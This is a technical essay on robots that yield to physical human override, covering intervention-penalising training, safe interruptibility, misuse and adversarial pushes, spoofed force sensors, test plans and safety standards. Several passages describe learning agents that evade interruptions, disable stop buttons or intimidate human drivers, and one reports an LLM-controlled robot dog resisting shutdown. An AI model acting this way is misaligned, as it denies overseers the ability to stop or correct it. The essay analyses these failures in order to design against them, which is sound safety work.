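RIFT and *Res-HIL* prevent the robot from learning to do nothing, but both still give a higher score to a policy that people interrupt less, whatever the reason. A robot can reduce interruptions by doing the job well, but it could also do so by keeping its arm out of reach or moving so fast that people are afraid to grab it. Adding a task reward doesn't discourage such evasion if the robot still completes the task.

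Measures of training progress can have the same ambiguity. *How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid* (2026) uses the share of time under human control, averaged over the last five attempts, as its main measure during training. This share falls when the robot improves, but it would also fall if people found it harder to take over. The paper separately measures how often the finished policy succeeds on its own, which would reveal a robot that needed fewer takeovers because it idled, but not one that had learned to evade them.

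### Safe interruptibility

A robot may learn to avoid interruptions even without an explicit penalty for them. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes inside and 1 for carrying in boxes from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person shuts the robot down and carries it in, so it earns nothing. Ignoring walking time, the robot earns an average of 0.5 for going outside. It learns to stay indoors, even though its designers cared more about the boxes outside.

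They call a learner safely interruptible if interruptions during training do not change what it eventually learns. It should end up with the policy that would be best if nobody ever interrupted it again. Whether this happens depends on how the algorithm estimates the value of an action. Q-learning, a standard method, moves its estimate towards

reward + γ × (value of the best next action)

where γ is slightly below 1 and discounts later rewards. A related method, Sarsa, uses the value of the action that the robot actually takes next.

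Suppose a robot approaches a person who forces it to stop half the time, and that at the next step carrying on is worth 10 and stopping is worth 2. With γ = 0.9 and no immediate reward, Q-learning values approaching the person at 0.9 × 10 = 9, however often people stop the robot. Sarsa values it at 0.9 × (0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2) = 5.4. If a detour that avoids the person is worth 7, the Sarsa robot takes it and the Q-learning robot does not. To remedy this, Orseau and Armstrong calculate Sarsa's update with an action drawn from the robot's own policy instead of the one the person imposed.

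Q-learning can learn from a takeover without learning to avoid the next one because it is off-policy, so it can learn the value of one way of acting while the robot acts in another. RLIF also uses an off-policy algorithm, but that is not enough because its −1 penalty is part of the reward, which every update includes. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, compared common algorithms and found that some ignore a supervisor's changes to their actions while others learn to avoid them. According to the survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a version of Sarsa that learns from the changed actions tries to disable the off-switch.

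The guarantee is hard to carry over to a real robot. The proof for Q-learning assumes a finite number of situations, each of which the robot visits again and again. To keep interruptions from blocking this exploration, the robot must sometimes ignore the stop signal during training, though less and less often. This would be dangerous if the robot were crushing someone's hand. Orseau and Armstrong also leave open whether policy-search methods, which adjust the policy directly and are common in robotics, can easily be made safe in this sense.

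Pushing a robot's arm creates a further problem that pressing a button does not. The theory treats an interruption as a temporary change of policy, so the training data must identify the resulting action as imposed. If the robot commands its arm to rise and a person pushes it down, an ordinary log pairs the command to rise with the downward motion. Q-learning would then treat the person as part of the physics of that place and might learn to avoid it. The software has to detect the takeover and mark the motion as the person's. Any push that the force estimator misses, and the first moments of those it detects, will still be recorded in the training data as the robot's own action.

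Orseau and Armstrong warn that deleting every interrupted attempt can introduce its own bias. If people step in only when the arm is about to knock over a glass, the fast movements left in the data will all be ones that went well.

### How ForceRFT divides the credit

*ForceRFT* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies part of this idea to a VLA on a real arm. The VLA stays fixed, and a small network uses the force at the wrist to adjust each of the VLA's commands by up to 1 mm and half a degree per axis. People can take over with a SpaceMouse, a type of 3D joystick. The reward is 1 for completing the task and 0 otherwise.

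Two critics, which predict future reward, learn only from stretches in which the robot acts alone. Their target is

reward + γ × β × (estimated value of the next step)

with β = 1 within such a stretch and β = 0 when a person takes over. Suppose the robot jams a plug, and a person takes over and inserts it 50 steps later. With γ = 0.99 and no cut, the jam could inherit a value of 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.6, and the robot might learn to get stuck wherever people tend to help. With β = 0, the jam earns nothing. The person's movements still contribute, but as examples for the adjusting network to imitate.

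The rule removes the reward for being rescued, but it does not make the robot indifferent to takeovers. Suppose the plug is nearly in, with an estimated value of 0.9, and somebody moves the arm aside for an unrelated reason. The target for that step is then 0 instead of about 0.89. If this happens half the time, the estimate drifts down to about 0.45, and ways of working that lead to fewer takeovers get higher estimates by comparison. The table compares what each method assigns to the last step before an outcome.

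| Outcome | RLIF | ForceRFT | Safely interruptible Q-learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot finishes the task | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Robot idles, nobody intervenes | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Person takes over | −1 | 0 | Value of carrying on |

The task reward in the last column is the same as in ForceRFT. To match that column, ForceRFT would have to keep β = 1 at a takeover and use the critics' own estimate for the position where the person took hold. The critics' estimates would then not reflect the person's judgement that something was wrong, so the robot would have to learn this from the imitated movements alone. That drawback seems worth accepting for a robot that people need to be able to stop.

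ForceRFT improves performance. After 30 minutes of training per task, the robot inserted a plug in 25 of 30 trials, placed a ring on a peg in 27 and wiped a whiteboard clean in 11. Training that imitated the corrections without the critics led to 19, 22 and 8 successes. Wang and colleagues did not test whether the robot learned to avoid takeovers. Their adjusting network had little ability to learn this, since it receives no camera images and can shift each command by only a millimetre.

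### Has any robot learned to evade a hand?

No published experiment appears to show a robot evading physical takeover because its training penalised interventions. The lander that avoided interventions by staying in the air was simulated. *Enter the Matrix* (2017) describes a grid world in which a learner can disable the stop button. The learner earns 10 points for each step at its workplace and loses 1 for each step elsewhere, so each step of an interruption leaves it 11 points worse off than a step at work. Disabling the button can therefore soon make up for the points lost on a short trip to reach it.

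The closest case on hardware, described in Palisade Research's *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!*, involves a different mechanism. A language model controlling a robot dog sometimes acted to prevent its shutdown after seeing a person press the button. Nobody took hold of the dog, and the report does not attribute the behaviour to a penalty for interventions.

The lack of examples is only mildly reassuring, because the real robots trained this way have had little opportunity to avoid a takeover. In RLIF and ForceRFT, the supervisor takes over with a handheld device that works regardless of the arm's position or stiffness. A policy that learns while people grab the arm could make takeovers rarer by stiffening the arm or keeping it out of reach.

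A robot could also learn to avoid takeovers by changing how the person behaves instead of how its arm moves. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) describes two self-driving cars on a narrow road. The driver in front often takes control to brake, which slows both cars, but never does so when the car behind is very close. The car behind therefore learns to follow too closely, which leaves the front driver afraid to brake even though the pedal still works.

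## People who use yielding to misuse the robot

Anyone can steer a robot that yields to every push. The methods described so far mostly assume that whoever takes hold of the robot wants to correct it or move it out of the way. A force estimate gives the size and direction of a push, but not who is pushing or why, so a compliant arm yields to a prankster as readily as to its owner.

Yielding helps thieves but makes little difference to vandals, who can kick over a stiff robot too. The four-legged robot that follows any pull of more than 10 N on its leash would follow a stranger out of the door, and a gripper that opens when somebody tugs on an object will give it to anyone who tugs. Someone could also push a yielding arm, with whatever it is holding, into a third person. Anyone can interrupt the robot's work by holding its wrist. An attacker who tampers with the sensors or software can make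 the robot yield to a push that never happened, or stay stiff when someone pushes it.

### What people do to robots in public

Much of the recent evidence concerns delivery robots, which are wheeled boxes without arms, so it shows what people attempt but not what a yielding robot would let them do. An analyst quoted in The Business Times' *This robot will deliver your food, if it doesn’t get smashed first* (2026) says roughly 5,000 of them operate in the United States, mostly without incident. Within the past year, a crowd in Los Angeles surrounded and beat one, and a man in Miami tried to throw one off a bridge. There are few statistics, partly because police learn of an attack only if somebody reports it. When a psychologist asked college students whether they would kick a delivery robot for $100, one in five said they would consider aggression.

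Spider's Web's *Roboty z jedzeniem ofiarami agresji. Wandali nie obchodzi, że czekasz na kebsa* (2026) reports that in 2020 about 2 per cent of deliveries by Kiwibot, an early service on the Berkeley campus, ended in an incident, such as somebody tipping the robot over, and that each incident cost several hundred to several thousand dollars. Even at $300 per incident, that would add $6 to the cost of each delivery on average, so one of the two figures may be too high.

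People interfere with robots for different reasons. Jacobs describes some incidents that look like attempted theft and others that look like frustration in *The rise of delivery robots is sparking vandalism, protests, and debate*. Interrupting a robot can also be a protest. Wilkins (2026) reports in *78-Year-Old Woman Hauled Off In Handcuffs After Blocking Delivery Robot* that police arrested a retired professor who had blocked a delivery robot.

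In an Osaka shopping centre, unsupervised groups of children deliberately blocked a robot called Robovie 2, which asked people in its way to step aside and moved off in the opposite direction if they didn't. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Children Beating Up Robot Inspires New Escape Maneuver System*, 74 per cent of the children interviewed later called the robot human-like, and half thought their behaviour was stressful or painful for it. In a later field study, *Too good to be true* (2024), passers-by stole from a small humanoid and handled it roughly, which nobody did to a person doing the same job. The robot asked them to stop, with mixed results.

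Nishiwaki, Brščić and Kanda (2024), in *Expressing Anger with Robot for Tackling the Onset of Robot Abuse*, review the countermeasures. One earlier robot escaped to busier places, which reduced the abuse but interrupted its work. In their laboratory experiment, a robot expressed anger at children who obstructed it. A "furious" version, with a loud, fast voice and a swinging arm, reduced the obstruction, while quiet anger and scolding did not. Both countermeasures conflict with physical override, because a robot that flees from people who block it, or shouts at them, also discourages a person who has a good reason to stop it.

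Fewer reports involve humanoids. During a livestream in Austin, the influencer IShowSpeed punched a humanoid called Rizzbot and held it in a headlock. According to FOX 7 Austin's *Rizzbot vs IShowspeed*, the owner's lawyer said that the robot tried to stand back up while IShowSpeed pinned it down, and that it was a total loss. The lawyer represents one side of a lawsuit, but a controller trained to keep a robot upright would plausibly push back this way, including against someone restraining the robot to protect a bystander.

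### Pushes chosen to make a robot fall

A robot's controller can pass ordinary push tests and still let the robot fall under a well-chosen series of pushes. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, trained a second network, the adversary, to topple a simulated four-legged ANYmal robot as it walked. The adversary could push the body with up to 100 N along each horizontal axis. Four standard tests with the same force limit, using constant, random or sudden pushes, caused no falls in 1,000 trials. The adversary made the robot fall every time, because it chose each push according to how the robot was moving.

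People found it much harder to topple the simulated robot. One hundred volunteers with a background in robotics each had five minutes to try, using joysticks that pushed the robot and changed its steering commands. Three succeeded, with average times ranging from 4 to 11.5 seconds. An adversary averaged 1.4 seconds, even though it could change its pushes only five times a second and did not receive the joint measurements. A passer-by is therefore unlikely to discover such a weakness by chance, though one who did could show others in a video.

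Random pushes during training helped the robot survive larger forces, but a new adversary still toppled it. Retraining on the adversary's attacks worked better. Shi and colleagues also attacked a tougher controller, which had been part of a winning entry in an underground robotics competition. The adversary failed when it used only one of three attacks (small forces on the feet, small errors in the measured tilt, or bad steering commands) but succeeded when it combined any two. On the real robot, the researchers tested only tilt errors and steering commands. The robot tipped over when the tilt errors could reach 3 degrees, but not when they were limited to 2. After retraining, it withstood errors of up to 5 degrees and extra pushes from an operator, with almost no change in how accurately it followed commands.

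Newer controllers tolerate stronger pushes. In *ADP* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026), the push that a humanoid survived 80 per cent of the time was 16.7 per cent stronger than with the best alternative tested. In *iGPC* (2026), simulated humanoids fell in under 1 per cent of trials when a push changed their speed by 1.5 to 2 metres per second, and in 17 to 23 per cent when the change was 2.5 to 3 metres per second. *HAFO* (2025) reports greater tolerance in most, but not all, of eight directions. Greater strength against preset pushes is useful, but the ANYmal results show that a robot can have it and still be weak against deliberately chosen pushes. None of these results settles whether training a robot to yield makes it easier to topple. Stepping with a push may save the robot from a fall, but it also gives the person more control over where its feet go.

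### False force readings

An attacker with access to the robot's software does not need to touch the robot. In *Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security* (2026), AI agents developed attacks on a simulated humanoid, including false tilt and position readings, and defences against them. The attacks disrupted 30 of 40 missions when the robot had no defences. The defences saved 11 missions in 90 further runs with attacks that had worked on the undefended robot, and they did not disrupt any of the eight runs without an attack. But each defence fixed specific failures, and later attacks got around it, for instance by keeping the false readings below its threshold.

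Yielding gives false force readings more influence over the robot. Under admittance control, a springless arm with a damping of 30 N·s/m would move at 0.67 metres per second in response to a false reading of 20 N, with nobody touching it. A reading stuck at zero would leave the arm stiff against a trapped person. Identifying people does not prevent either fault. Engineers can compare two independent measurements, such as touch-sensitive skin and motor current, and enforce speed limits in the motor drives, where the force software cannot change them. The extra sensors cost money, and the two measurements can disagree when nothing is wrong, as when a person pushes part of the arm that the skin does not cover.

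A human supervisor may also be too slow. *Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Learned Telesurgery Policies* (2026) found that observers took seconds to notice an attack on a surgical policy's camera images. The study left attacks on force measurements to future work.

Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents*, catalogue 58 attack records and 61 defence records, and caution that such counts measure research attention, not how often attacks happen. In one of their examples, a robot reads malicious text in a room correctly but mistakes it for a command. A robot could make the same mistake with a push, which also comes from its surroundings, and designers have to choose how much authority a push should have.

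### Limits that apply to every hand

The simplest defence is to limit the arm's speed while it yields. With the damping of 30 N·s/m from the earlier examples, a steady 40 N push moves a springless arm at 1.3 metres per second. Limiting the same push to 0.25 metres per second requires damping of 160 N·s/m. A gentle 10 N push then moves the arm at only 0.06 metres per second, which is slow for somebody freeing a trapped hand. Raising the damping only as the arm nears the speed limit avoids most of this slowdown.

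Caps on force and energy limit how hard the arm can hit someone, but they do not make what it is holding safe. A knife or a pan of boiling water can injure a person at energies that would be harmless coming from a padded arm.

Designers can also define zones that the robot resists being pushed into, such as the space around a stove or a child. The controller simulates a stiff spring that pushes the arm back once it crosses the boundary. With a stiffness of 2,000 N/m, a 100 N push moves the arm 5 cm into the zone, so the boundary needs a margin. A zone around a child works only if the robot can locate the child. A zone can also block the only direction in which someone could push the arm to free a trapped hand, so the robot needs another way to release the hand, such as opening its gripper or moving its base.

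A standing humanoid can't enforce a zone against a strong adult. If a 35 kg robot stands with its centre of mass 10 cm from the edge of its feet, its weight resists tipping with about 34 Nm. A sideways push of more than 34 N on a wrist one metre above the floor then forces it to lean or step, and stepping away from the push may take it into the zone.

### Who may do what

Robots can recognise authorised people by their faces, badges or phones, and yield only to them. But a badge shows only that its owner is nearby, and a camera may not show whose hand is on the arm. Authorised people can also misuse a robot. In October 2026, German police seized a humanoid in Cologne that had allegedly touched a 16-year-old girl indecently. One of the two suspects is the robot's presumed owner, according to Pulse Nigeria's *German police arrest robot after it sexually harassed 16-year-old girl at restaurant*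 (2026). Investigators were examining whether the pair had steered the robot remotely or programmed its movements, and had not charged either of them. The case did not involve anyone pushing the robot, but an owner could also misuse an arm that yields when pushed.

A robot can require a second signal, such as a spoken phrase or a button press, before a full takeover, so that an accidental grip does not change the task. This stops a stranger only if they do not know the phrase or cannot reach the button. The person taking over also needs a quiet room for the phrase or a free hand for the button.

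Logs help people investigate misuse after it happens. In Hollister, California, a pavement-survey robot recorded a man hitting it, and police later identified two suspects in attacks on such robots, according to CBS News' *California pair accused of hitting, pouring beer on robots analyzing sidewalks*. But some residents already feel watched by delivery robots, and constant filming would be more intrusive in a home. A log of forces, contact positions and control modes is more private and can show how a robot came to hit somebody, but not who pushed the robot.

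The strongest objection to authentication is that the nearest person in an emergency may be a stranger. If a robot arm is pressing on a customer's hand, whoever is beside it should be able to push it away without waiting for the manager. A list of authorised users also covers only the people the owner expected. On 15 June 2026, a DoorDash delivery robot drove into a police operation in Chandler, Arizona. *A DoorDash Delivery Robot Wandered Into an Active SWAT Scene* (Prada, 2026) reports that officers repeatedly ordered it to turn around. No operator was present, so DoorDash had to send a technician to remove it, according to *Robot refuses to leave active SWAT scene in Arizona* (Geo News, 2026). The company said that the robot had stopped and waited safely, but the officers needed it to leave.

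A graded rule addresses much of this objection. Anyone may stop the robot or deflect it, which means pushing it aside within the speed limits and outside the protected zones. Only authorised people may direct it, which means steering it somewhere new, changing its task or making it hand over what it is carrying. Anyone should still be able to open a gripper that has closed on a finger.

Small deflections add up. A person allowed to push a robot 20 cm aside can do it ten times and move it two metres. The controller therefore has to measure the total distance from the point of first contact, without resetting when the person lets go. A limit of one metre on a wheeled base would make it harder to lead the robot away, but the officers in Chandler could then have moved the robot only one metre from where it had stopped. Several delivery companies already employ remote supervisors, who could extend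 the limit. None of this stops a thief who can lift the robot. Spider's Web describes a group in fancy dress in Leeds who picked up a delivery robot and threw it into the bushes.

Letting anyone stop the robot also lets children and protesters interrupt its work. For most jobs this is acceptable, because a delay, such as a late meal, does less harm than an injury, such as a crushed hand. Restarting needs more care. If only an authorised person on site can restart the robot, a child can disable it for an afternoon with one touch. If it restarts on a timer, it may move while somebody's hand is still under the arm. A remote supervisor who checks the camera before restarting the robot can avoid both problems if the connection works and the camera has a clear view.

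### A mug of tea and a child

Suppose that an arm on a heavy wheeled base is holding an open mug of hot tea, and a child is standing 60 cm to its left. A bystander pushes the arm towards the child with a steady 40 N. The mug is 7 cm wide, and the tea is 1 cm below the rim. When the mug accelerates sideways, the surface tilts by an angle whose tangent is the acceleration divided by gravity. Ignoring sloshing, the tea spills above

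(1 cm / 3.5 cm) × 9.8 m/s² = 2.8 m/s²

If the controller makes the arm behave like a 4 kg mass with a damping of 30 N·s/m and no spring, a 40 N push initially accelerates it at 10 m/s², which spills the tea at once, and the arm reaches the child in about 0.6 seconds. Requiring a second signal for full takeover hardly helps if the arm softens before that signal is given. With a spring of 50 N/m, the same push still moves the arm 80 cm, and it reaches the child in 0.8 seconds.

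Making the arm behave like a 15 kg mass with a damping of 160 N·s/m keeps this push from spilling the tea, though a harder shove still would. The arm now takes 2.5 seconds to reach the child. If the robot also enforces a 40 cm zone around the child, the mug stops about 3 cm inside the zone, 37 cm from the child.

A good rule must also work when the bystander pushes the mug away because the child has come too close, and when the owner pushes it towards the child.

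| Rule | Stranger pushes towards child | Stranger pushes away | Owner pushes towards child |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yield to any hand | Spills, arrives in 0.6 s | Moves away, spills | Spills, arrives in 0.6 s |
| Soften, second signal for takeover | Spills, arrives in 0.8 s | Moves away, spills | Spills, arrives in 0.8 s |
| Yield only to authorised people | Stays put | Stays put | Spills, arrives in 0.6 s |
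| Speed and acceleration limits | Arrives in 2.5 s | Moves away slowly | Arrives in 2.5 s |
| Graded authority, limits and zone | Stops 37 cm away | Moves away slowly | Stops 37 cm away |

Logging would not change any of these outcomes. Authentication protects the child from the stranger's push, but it also stops the stranger from moving the tea to safety, and it does not restrict the owner. In the last row, the limits and the zone protect the child, and they must apply to the owner too. Graded authority matters afterwards because it lets the stranger hold the mug away from the child but not make the robot carry it elsewhere or pour it.

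The zone fails if the child is hidden behind a counter. The only remaining safeguard is then the robot's speed limit, which gives an adult about two seconds to intervene. A lid on the mug would remove most of the danger in every row of the table.

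## Testing and certifying that a robot yields

The times and distances in the mug example are for an arm that behaves as its designers intended. To find out whether it does, testers have to take hold of the robot many times, in many postures, and measure how it responds.

### A test plan

The 224-trial simulation that Li and colleagues ran on CompliantBot is a good starting point for testing physical override, but it did not include upward or downward pulls, forces above 10 N, objects in the robot's hands, or attempts to take over the task.

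A fuller plan could keep the seven body parts and eight horizontal directions, and add up and down. It could use four forces: 5 N for a light touch, 15 N for a guiding hand, 40 N for a firm pull and 100 N for a person in a panic. Testers would repeat each combination in five phases of the robot's work.

| Phase | What the tester does | What the robot should do |
|---|---|---|
| Moving with an empty hand | Pushes briefly, then lets go | Give way, then carry on |
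| Reaching for a cup | Takes hold and leads the robot elsewhere | Follow, and stay there after release |
| Carrying a full cup | Leads the robot aside | Follow without spilling or dropping |
| Wiping a table | Pulls the robot away from the table | Stop pressing and move with the pull |
| Walking | Takes hold and keeps that body part in place | Stop or turn without falling |

This makes 7 × 10 × 4 × 5 = 1,400 combinations. Ten repeats of each, at two minutes per trial, would take about 470 hours. Simulation can cover them all, and a random sample on the real robot can show whether the simulation is accurate.

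Testers should also choose the moment of contact at random, because a fixed moment could miss the worst case, such as a grab just after the VLA has sent a new chunk of actions. A policy that stops reliably at the start of a task can also fail in the middle, as the SAFI tests showed. *Physical AI Safety* (Gill-Lakhowal, 2026) recommends random timing when testing how industrial robots respond to losing their authorisation partway through a job. Testers withdraw the authorisation at random points, compare the robot's behaviour with an approved exit plan, and record how quickly the withdrawal reaches the motors.

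In part of the test plan, nobody touches the robot. It lifts a heavy jug, scrubs hard and brushes against the edge of a table, and the testers count how often it yields anyway.

### What to measure

Six measures cover most of what matters to a person holding the robot:

- Time to yield: how long the robot takes, once the pull passes 5 N, to start moving with the person's hand.
- Peak force: the highest force between the person and the robot.
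- Displacement: how far the held part moves along the pull, compared with the same task without a pull.
- Falls and drops: how often the robot falls over or loses what it is carrying.
- False yielding: how many times an hour the robot gives way with nobody touching it.
- Recovery: what the robot does after the person lets go.

The tester needs a handle with its own force sensor and external cameras that track the robot. The tester can't rely on the robot's own force estimate, because a robot that fails to yield may have failed to detect the force.

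Recovery should be defined differently for brief pushes and takeovers. Li and colleagues compare the robot's tracking error after release with its error in a run without a pull, so a robot scores best by returning completely to its task. This suits a brief push. But after a takeover, a robot that left its hand where the person put it, 20 cm from the plan, would score poorly, and one that snatched the cup back would score well. For takeovers, testers should instead measure how far the hand moves between release and the person's signal to resume, with zero as the ideal.

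Falls can distort the other measures. Li and colleagues calculate displacement, force and recovery only from trials that the robot completed both with and without the pull. This makes the comparison fair but leaves the worst trials out of the averages. SoftMimic, for example, failed about 9 per cent of its trials under a steady pull, and its displacement figure excludes those trials.

### When giving way lowers the score

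A benchmark for humanoids under load shows how much depends on the choice of measure. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ThorArena*, recorded people's movements and the forces on their hands in six tasks, including wiping a table, pushing a chair and carrying an object together. A simulator then plays the forces back on a robot's hands while it copies the movements. The score for each recording is

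score = 100 × exp(−E / 15 cm) × share of the recording completed

E combines the robot's average position error under weak, medium and strong forces:

E² = 0.2 × (weak)² + 0.3 × (medium)² + 0.5 × (strong)²

A firm robot that stays within 3 cm of the reference throughout would score 82. Suppose a second robot is just as accurate under weak and medium forces but yields to strong ones, where its average error rises to 10 cm. It would score 61, even though it completes the task. The firm robot would still score 65 if it fell over with a fifth of the recording left. Yielding also can't reduce the forces, because they come from a recording.

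| Controller | Score with forces | Score without forces | Share completed, with forces | Error, strong forces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thor2 | 81.7 | 84.3 | 100% | 3.4 cm |
| TWIST2 | 73.8 | 81.0 | 94% | 4.1 cm |
| GMT | 71.1 | 79.3 | 92% | 4.2 cm |
| SONIC | 70.0 | 78.4 | 96% | 5.4 cm |

SONIC, Nvidia's motion controller, has the lowest score but the second-highest completion rate, and its power use rises least under strong forces. Yu and colleagues suggest that it gives way to keep its balance. This can explain only part of its low score, because SONIC also comes last without any forces, 5.9 points behind Thor2. With forces, the gap grows to 11.7 points. SONIC is also not very soft, since its average error is only 1 cm larger under strong forces than under weak ones, and it was one of the stiff controllers in Cai and colleagues' hardware tests. Thor2 also had an advantage, because its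 developers trained it on data from the same project.

The scoring makes sense for pushing a chair, because a robot that yields to the chair doesn't move it. The same score would be misleading as a measure of whether a person can move the robot.

Work on official test methods has also concentrated on stability. The standards body ASTM International (2023) announced a proposed test of how well legged robots walk without falling over when disturbed. A stiff robot that kept its footing would do well on it. According to Prather's *The Future of Humanoid Standards*, a study group of the engineering association IEEE called for new tests of stability and falls, along with guidance on human-robot interaction.

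Measuring displacement instead can also favour the wrong robot. In one of Li and colleagues' tests, a soft spring pulled on the robots. SoftMimic moved 11.5 cm and CompliantBot 10.3 cm, yet SoftMimic bore the higher average force, 6.95 N against 6.56 N. This may be because Li and colleagues measured displacement in the last second of the pull but force over all three seconds, so a robot that resists at first and gives way late can travel just as far as one that yields throughout.

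Displacement also doesn't measure how much force the person had to apply. A wrist that moves 20 cm under 15 N gets the same result as one that needs 70 N to move that far. The largest displacement would come from a robot that topples towards the person.

A pass mark has to count only trials in which the robot meets every condition. For example, a trial might count if the wrist moves 20 cm within a second, the peak force is no more than 15 N, and the robot neither falls nor drops anything. Scoring each condition separately can overstate the robot's performance. If it meets each of these four conditions in 95 per cent of trials, and the failures are unrelated, it meets all four in only 81 per cent.

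### Ten successes out of ten

The soft controllers in Cai and colleagues' hardware tests passed ten attempts out of ten. If a robot failed in 26 per cent of all attempts, it would still have a 5 per cent chance of ten straight successes, because 0.74¹⁰ is about 0.05. Ten successes therefore rule out a failure rate above 26 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, and nothing lower. For n trials without a failure, the upper limit is

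1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n when n is large

| Trials without a failure | Failure rate could still be |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 224 | 1.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 3 million | 0.0001% |

Li and colleagues trained CompliantBot twice and reported an average completion rate of 99.78 per cent. That average and its spread are consistent with one version completing all 224 trials and the other completing 223. A single failure in 224 trials raises the upper limit on the failure rate from 1.3 to 2.1 per cent.

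These limits hold only if the trials are a random sample of the situations they are supposed to represent. The researchers chose the grid of 224 scenarios, and it provides little evidence about what happens when a person grabs both wrists at once. Running the same grid again in the same simulator adds almost no information. The four-legged robot in the previous section completed 1,000 standard trials without a fall, which would put its failure rate below 0.3 per cent, yet the adversary toppled it every time.

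### One failure in a million hours

Safety engineers set failure targets per hour instead of per trial. ISO 13849, the standard for the safety-related parts of control systems, gives safety functions a performance level from a to e based on how often they fail in a way that leaves people unprotected. Level d, the usual level for industrial robots, allows less than one such failure in a million hours.

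Earlier editions of ISO 10218, the industrial robot standard, required level d for all safety functions. The 2025 edition gives most functions their own default level, according to IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, and designers can depart from it if they do a more thorough risk assessment. The default is d for a protective stop, triggered by a safety device such as a light curtain, and for the function that holds a robot to a reduced speed of at most 250 millimetres per second. The default for the emergency stop is c, which means fewer than three dangerous failures per million hours.

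Very weak robots, known as Class I, usually need only level b, which allows up to ten. The class depends on the arm's maximum capability, ignoring any limits its safety functions impose (Freda and Pera, 2025). A strong robot with a soft controller is therefore not Class I.

A robot would have to run for three million hours, or 342 years, without a dangerous failure to demonstrate level d with 95 per cent confidence by trials alone. A hundred robots running day and night would need 3.4 years, or 5.4 years if one of them failed once. CompliantBot's 224 trials of ten seconds add up to 37 minutes. Even without a failure, they would show only that the robot fails less than about five times an hour, though it is pulled far more in those minutes than it would be in normal work.

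Trials look more practical for a robot that people rarely touch. If somebody takes hold of it once every 100 hours, it can fail to yield in one hold out of 10,000 and still endanger a person only once in a million hours. About 30,000 holds without a failure would establish that failure rate, and a mechanical rig that pulled once a minute could finish in 500 hours. But the rig would have to pull the way people do, using rare and awkward grips as often as they do, and nobody has those statistics for humanoids. Developers would also have to repeat the test whenever they retrained the network.

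Engineers normally show by calculation that a design meets level d. For example, if a torque-limiting circuit fails dangerously once in 50 years on average, it has 2.3 dangerous failures per million hours, which is too many. The designer adds a second circuit, and each checks the other and stops the machine if they disagree. If 2 per cent of faults disable both circuits at once, and the checks catch the rest in time, the rate of dangerous failures drops to about 0.05 per million hours.

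This method doesn't work for a learned policy. A circuit fails because a part wears out or breaks, at a rate that its maker can estimate. A network that makes the robot push back against a certain grip has no broken part, and it will do the same thing every time that situation occurs. A second copy of the network would make the same mistake, so comparing the two wouldn't detect it.

### A separate monitor

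Designers usually leave the policy out of the safety function. A separate safety-rated monitor measures a few quantities, such as speed and torque, and stops the robot if any of them passes its limit. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024) includes this arrangement, in which functions without AI protect people from equipment that AI controls. The monitor's logic is short enough for engineers to check every path through it, and it works the same way whatever the policy commands.

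A monitor for yielding might block the policy's arm commands and let the arm float if somebody has pulled on the arm with more than 20 N for a second and it has moved less than 2 cm. The rule is simple, but everything it relies on has to be as dependable as the rule. A force estimate from motor current would be a weak basis for it, because friction adds an error of several newtons.

Such a rule detects only an arm that won't move, so a robot can yield, then put the cup back on the loose shelf, and still comply.

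NVIDIA sells a robot computer with a safety processor that has its own power supply, clock and connections and is physically isolated from the part that runs the AI. Agility is building this computer into the system that detects people near its humanoid, Digit. Mantis Robotics (2026) announced that its industrial arm, which slows down when its sensors detect something nearby, had been certified to ISO 10218 and ISO 13849, with every safety function at level d. These are the companies' own accounts, but the Mantis certificate does show that a robot arm can work at high speed without a fence and still meet level d.

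A balancing robot is harder to protect because the monitor can't simply cut the power. The robot would fall, and the fall may be more dangerous than whatever triggered the stop, as Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision* points out. The monitor could instead switch to a simple, verified controller that only stops the robot and makes it crouch.

Whether that works depends on how the robot is moving at the time. If its legs act like a simple pendulum, it can stop without another step only if the point

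x + v × √(h/g)

lies within the area its feet cover. Here x is the horizontal position of the centre of mass, v is its speed, h is its height and g is gravitational acceleration. With h = 0.9 m, the square root is 0.30 seconds. If the toes are 10 cm ahead of the centre of mass, the robot can stop on the spot only from speeds below 0.33 metres per second. At a slow walk of 0.5 metres per second, the point lies 15 cm ahead, so the robot has to take at least one more step.

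The backup controller therefore has to be able to make the robot walk as well as crouch, starting from any posture the learned policy has left it in, perhaps while a person is pulling on its arm. Verifying this is far harder than verifying a torque limit. If the maker relies on the learned motion controller to do this instead, that controller becomes part of the safety function. The monitor can still limit the speed and torque of the arms while the legs keep working. A heavy wheeled base avoids the problem altogether.

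### Standards and law in late 2026

Industrial arms already have a standard, ISO 10218:2025, which covers arms that people guide by hand and arms that limit their own force. It requires a normal stop in addition to the emergency stop, which must halt the robot safely, for example without releasing its load.

In the European Union, a machine that meets a listed standard is presumed to satisfy the legal requirements the standard covers. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2015* (2026) added both parts of ISO 10218:2025 to the list under the Machinery Directive on 7 September 2026. The same decision repeals that list from 20 January 2027, when the Machinery Regulation replaces the Directive. After that, manufacturers who want the presumption need to use standards that the Commission has listed under the Regulation.

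Humanoids don't yet have their own safety standard. ISO 25785-1, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, had reached the committee-draft stage by mid-2026. It covers robots that need active control to stay balanced and "could become unstable in the absence of power", however many legs or wheels they have. A second part will cover their use in particular applications.

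The project began in May 2025 on a 36-month schedule, so publication is due around May 2028, according to ZDNet Korea's *"휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화*. More than 120 experts from 17 countries are taking part. China separately plans at least 100 humanoid standards by 2028, including testing methods, according to Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026).

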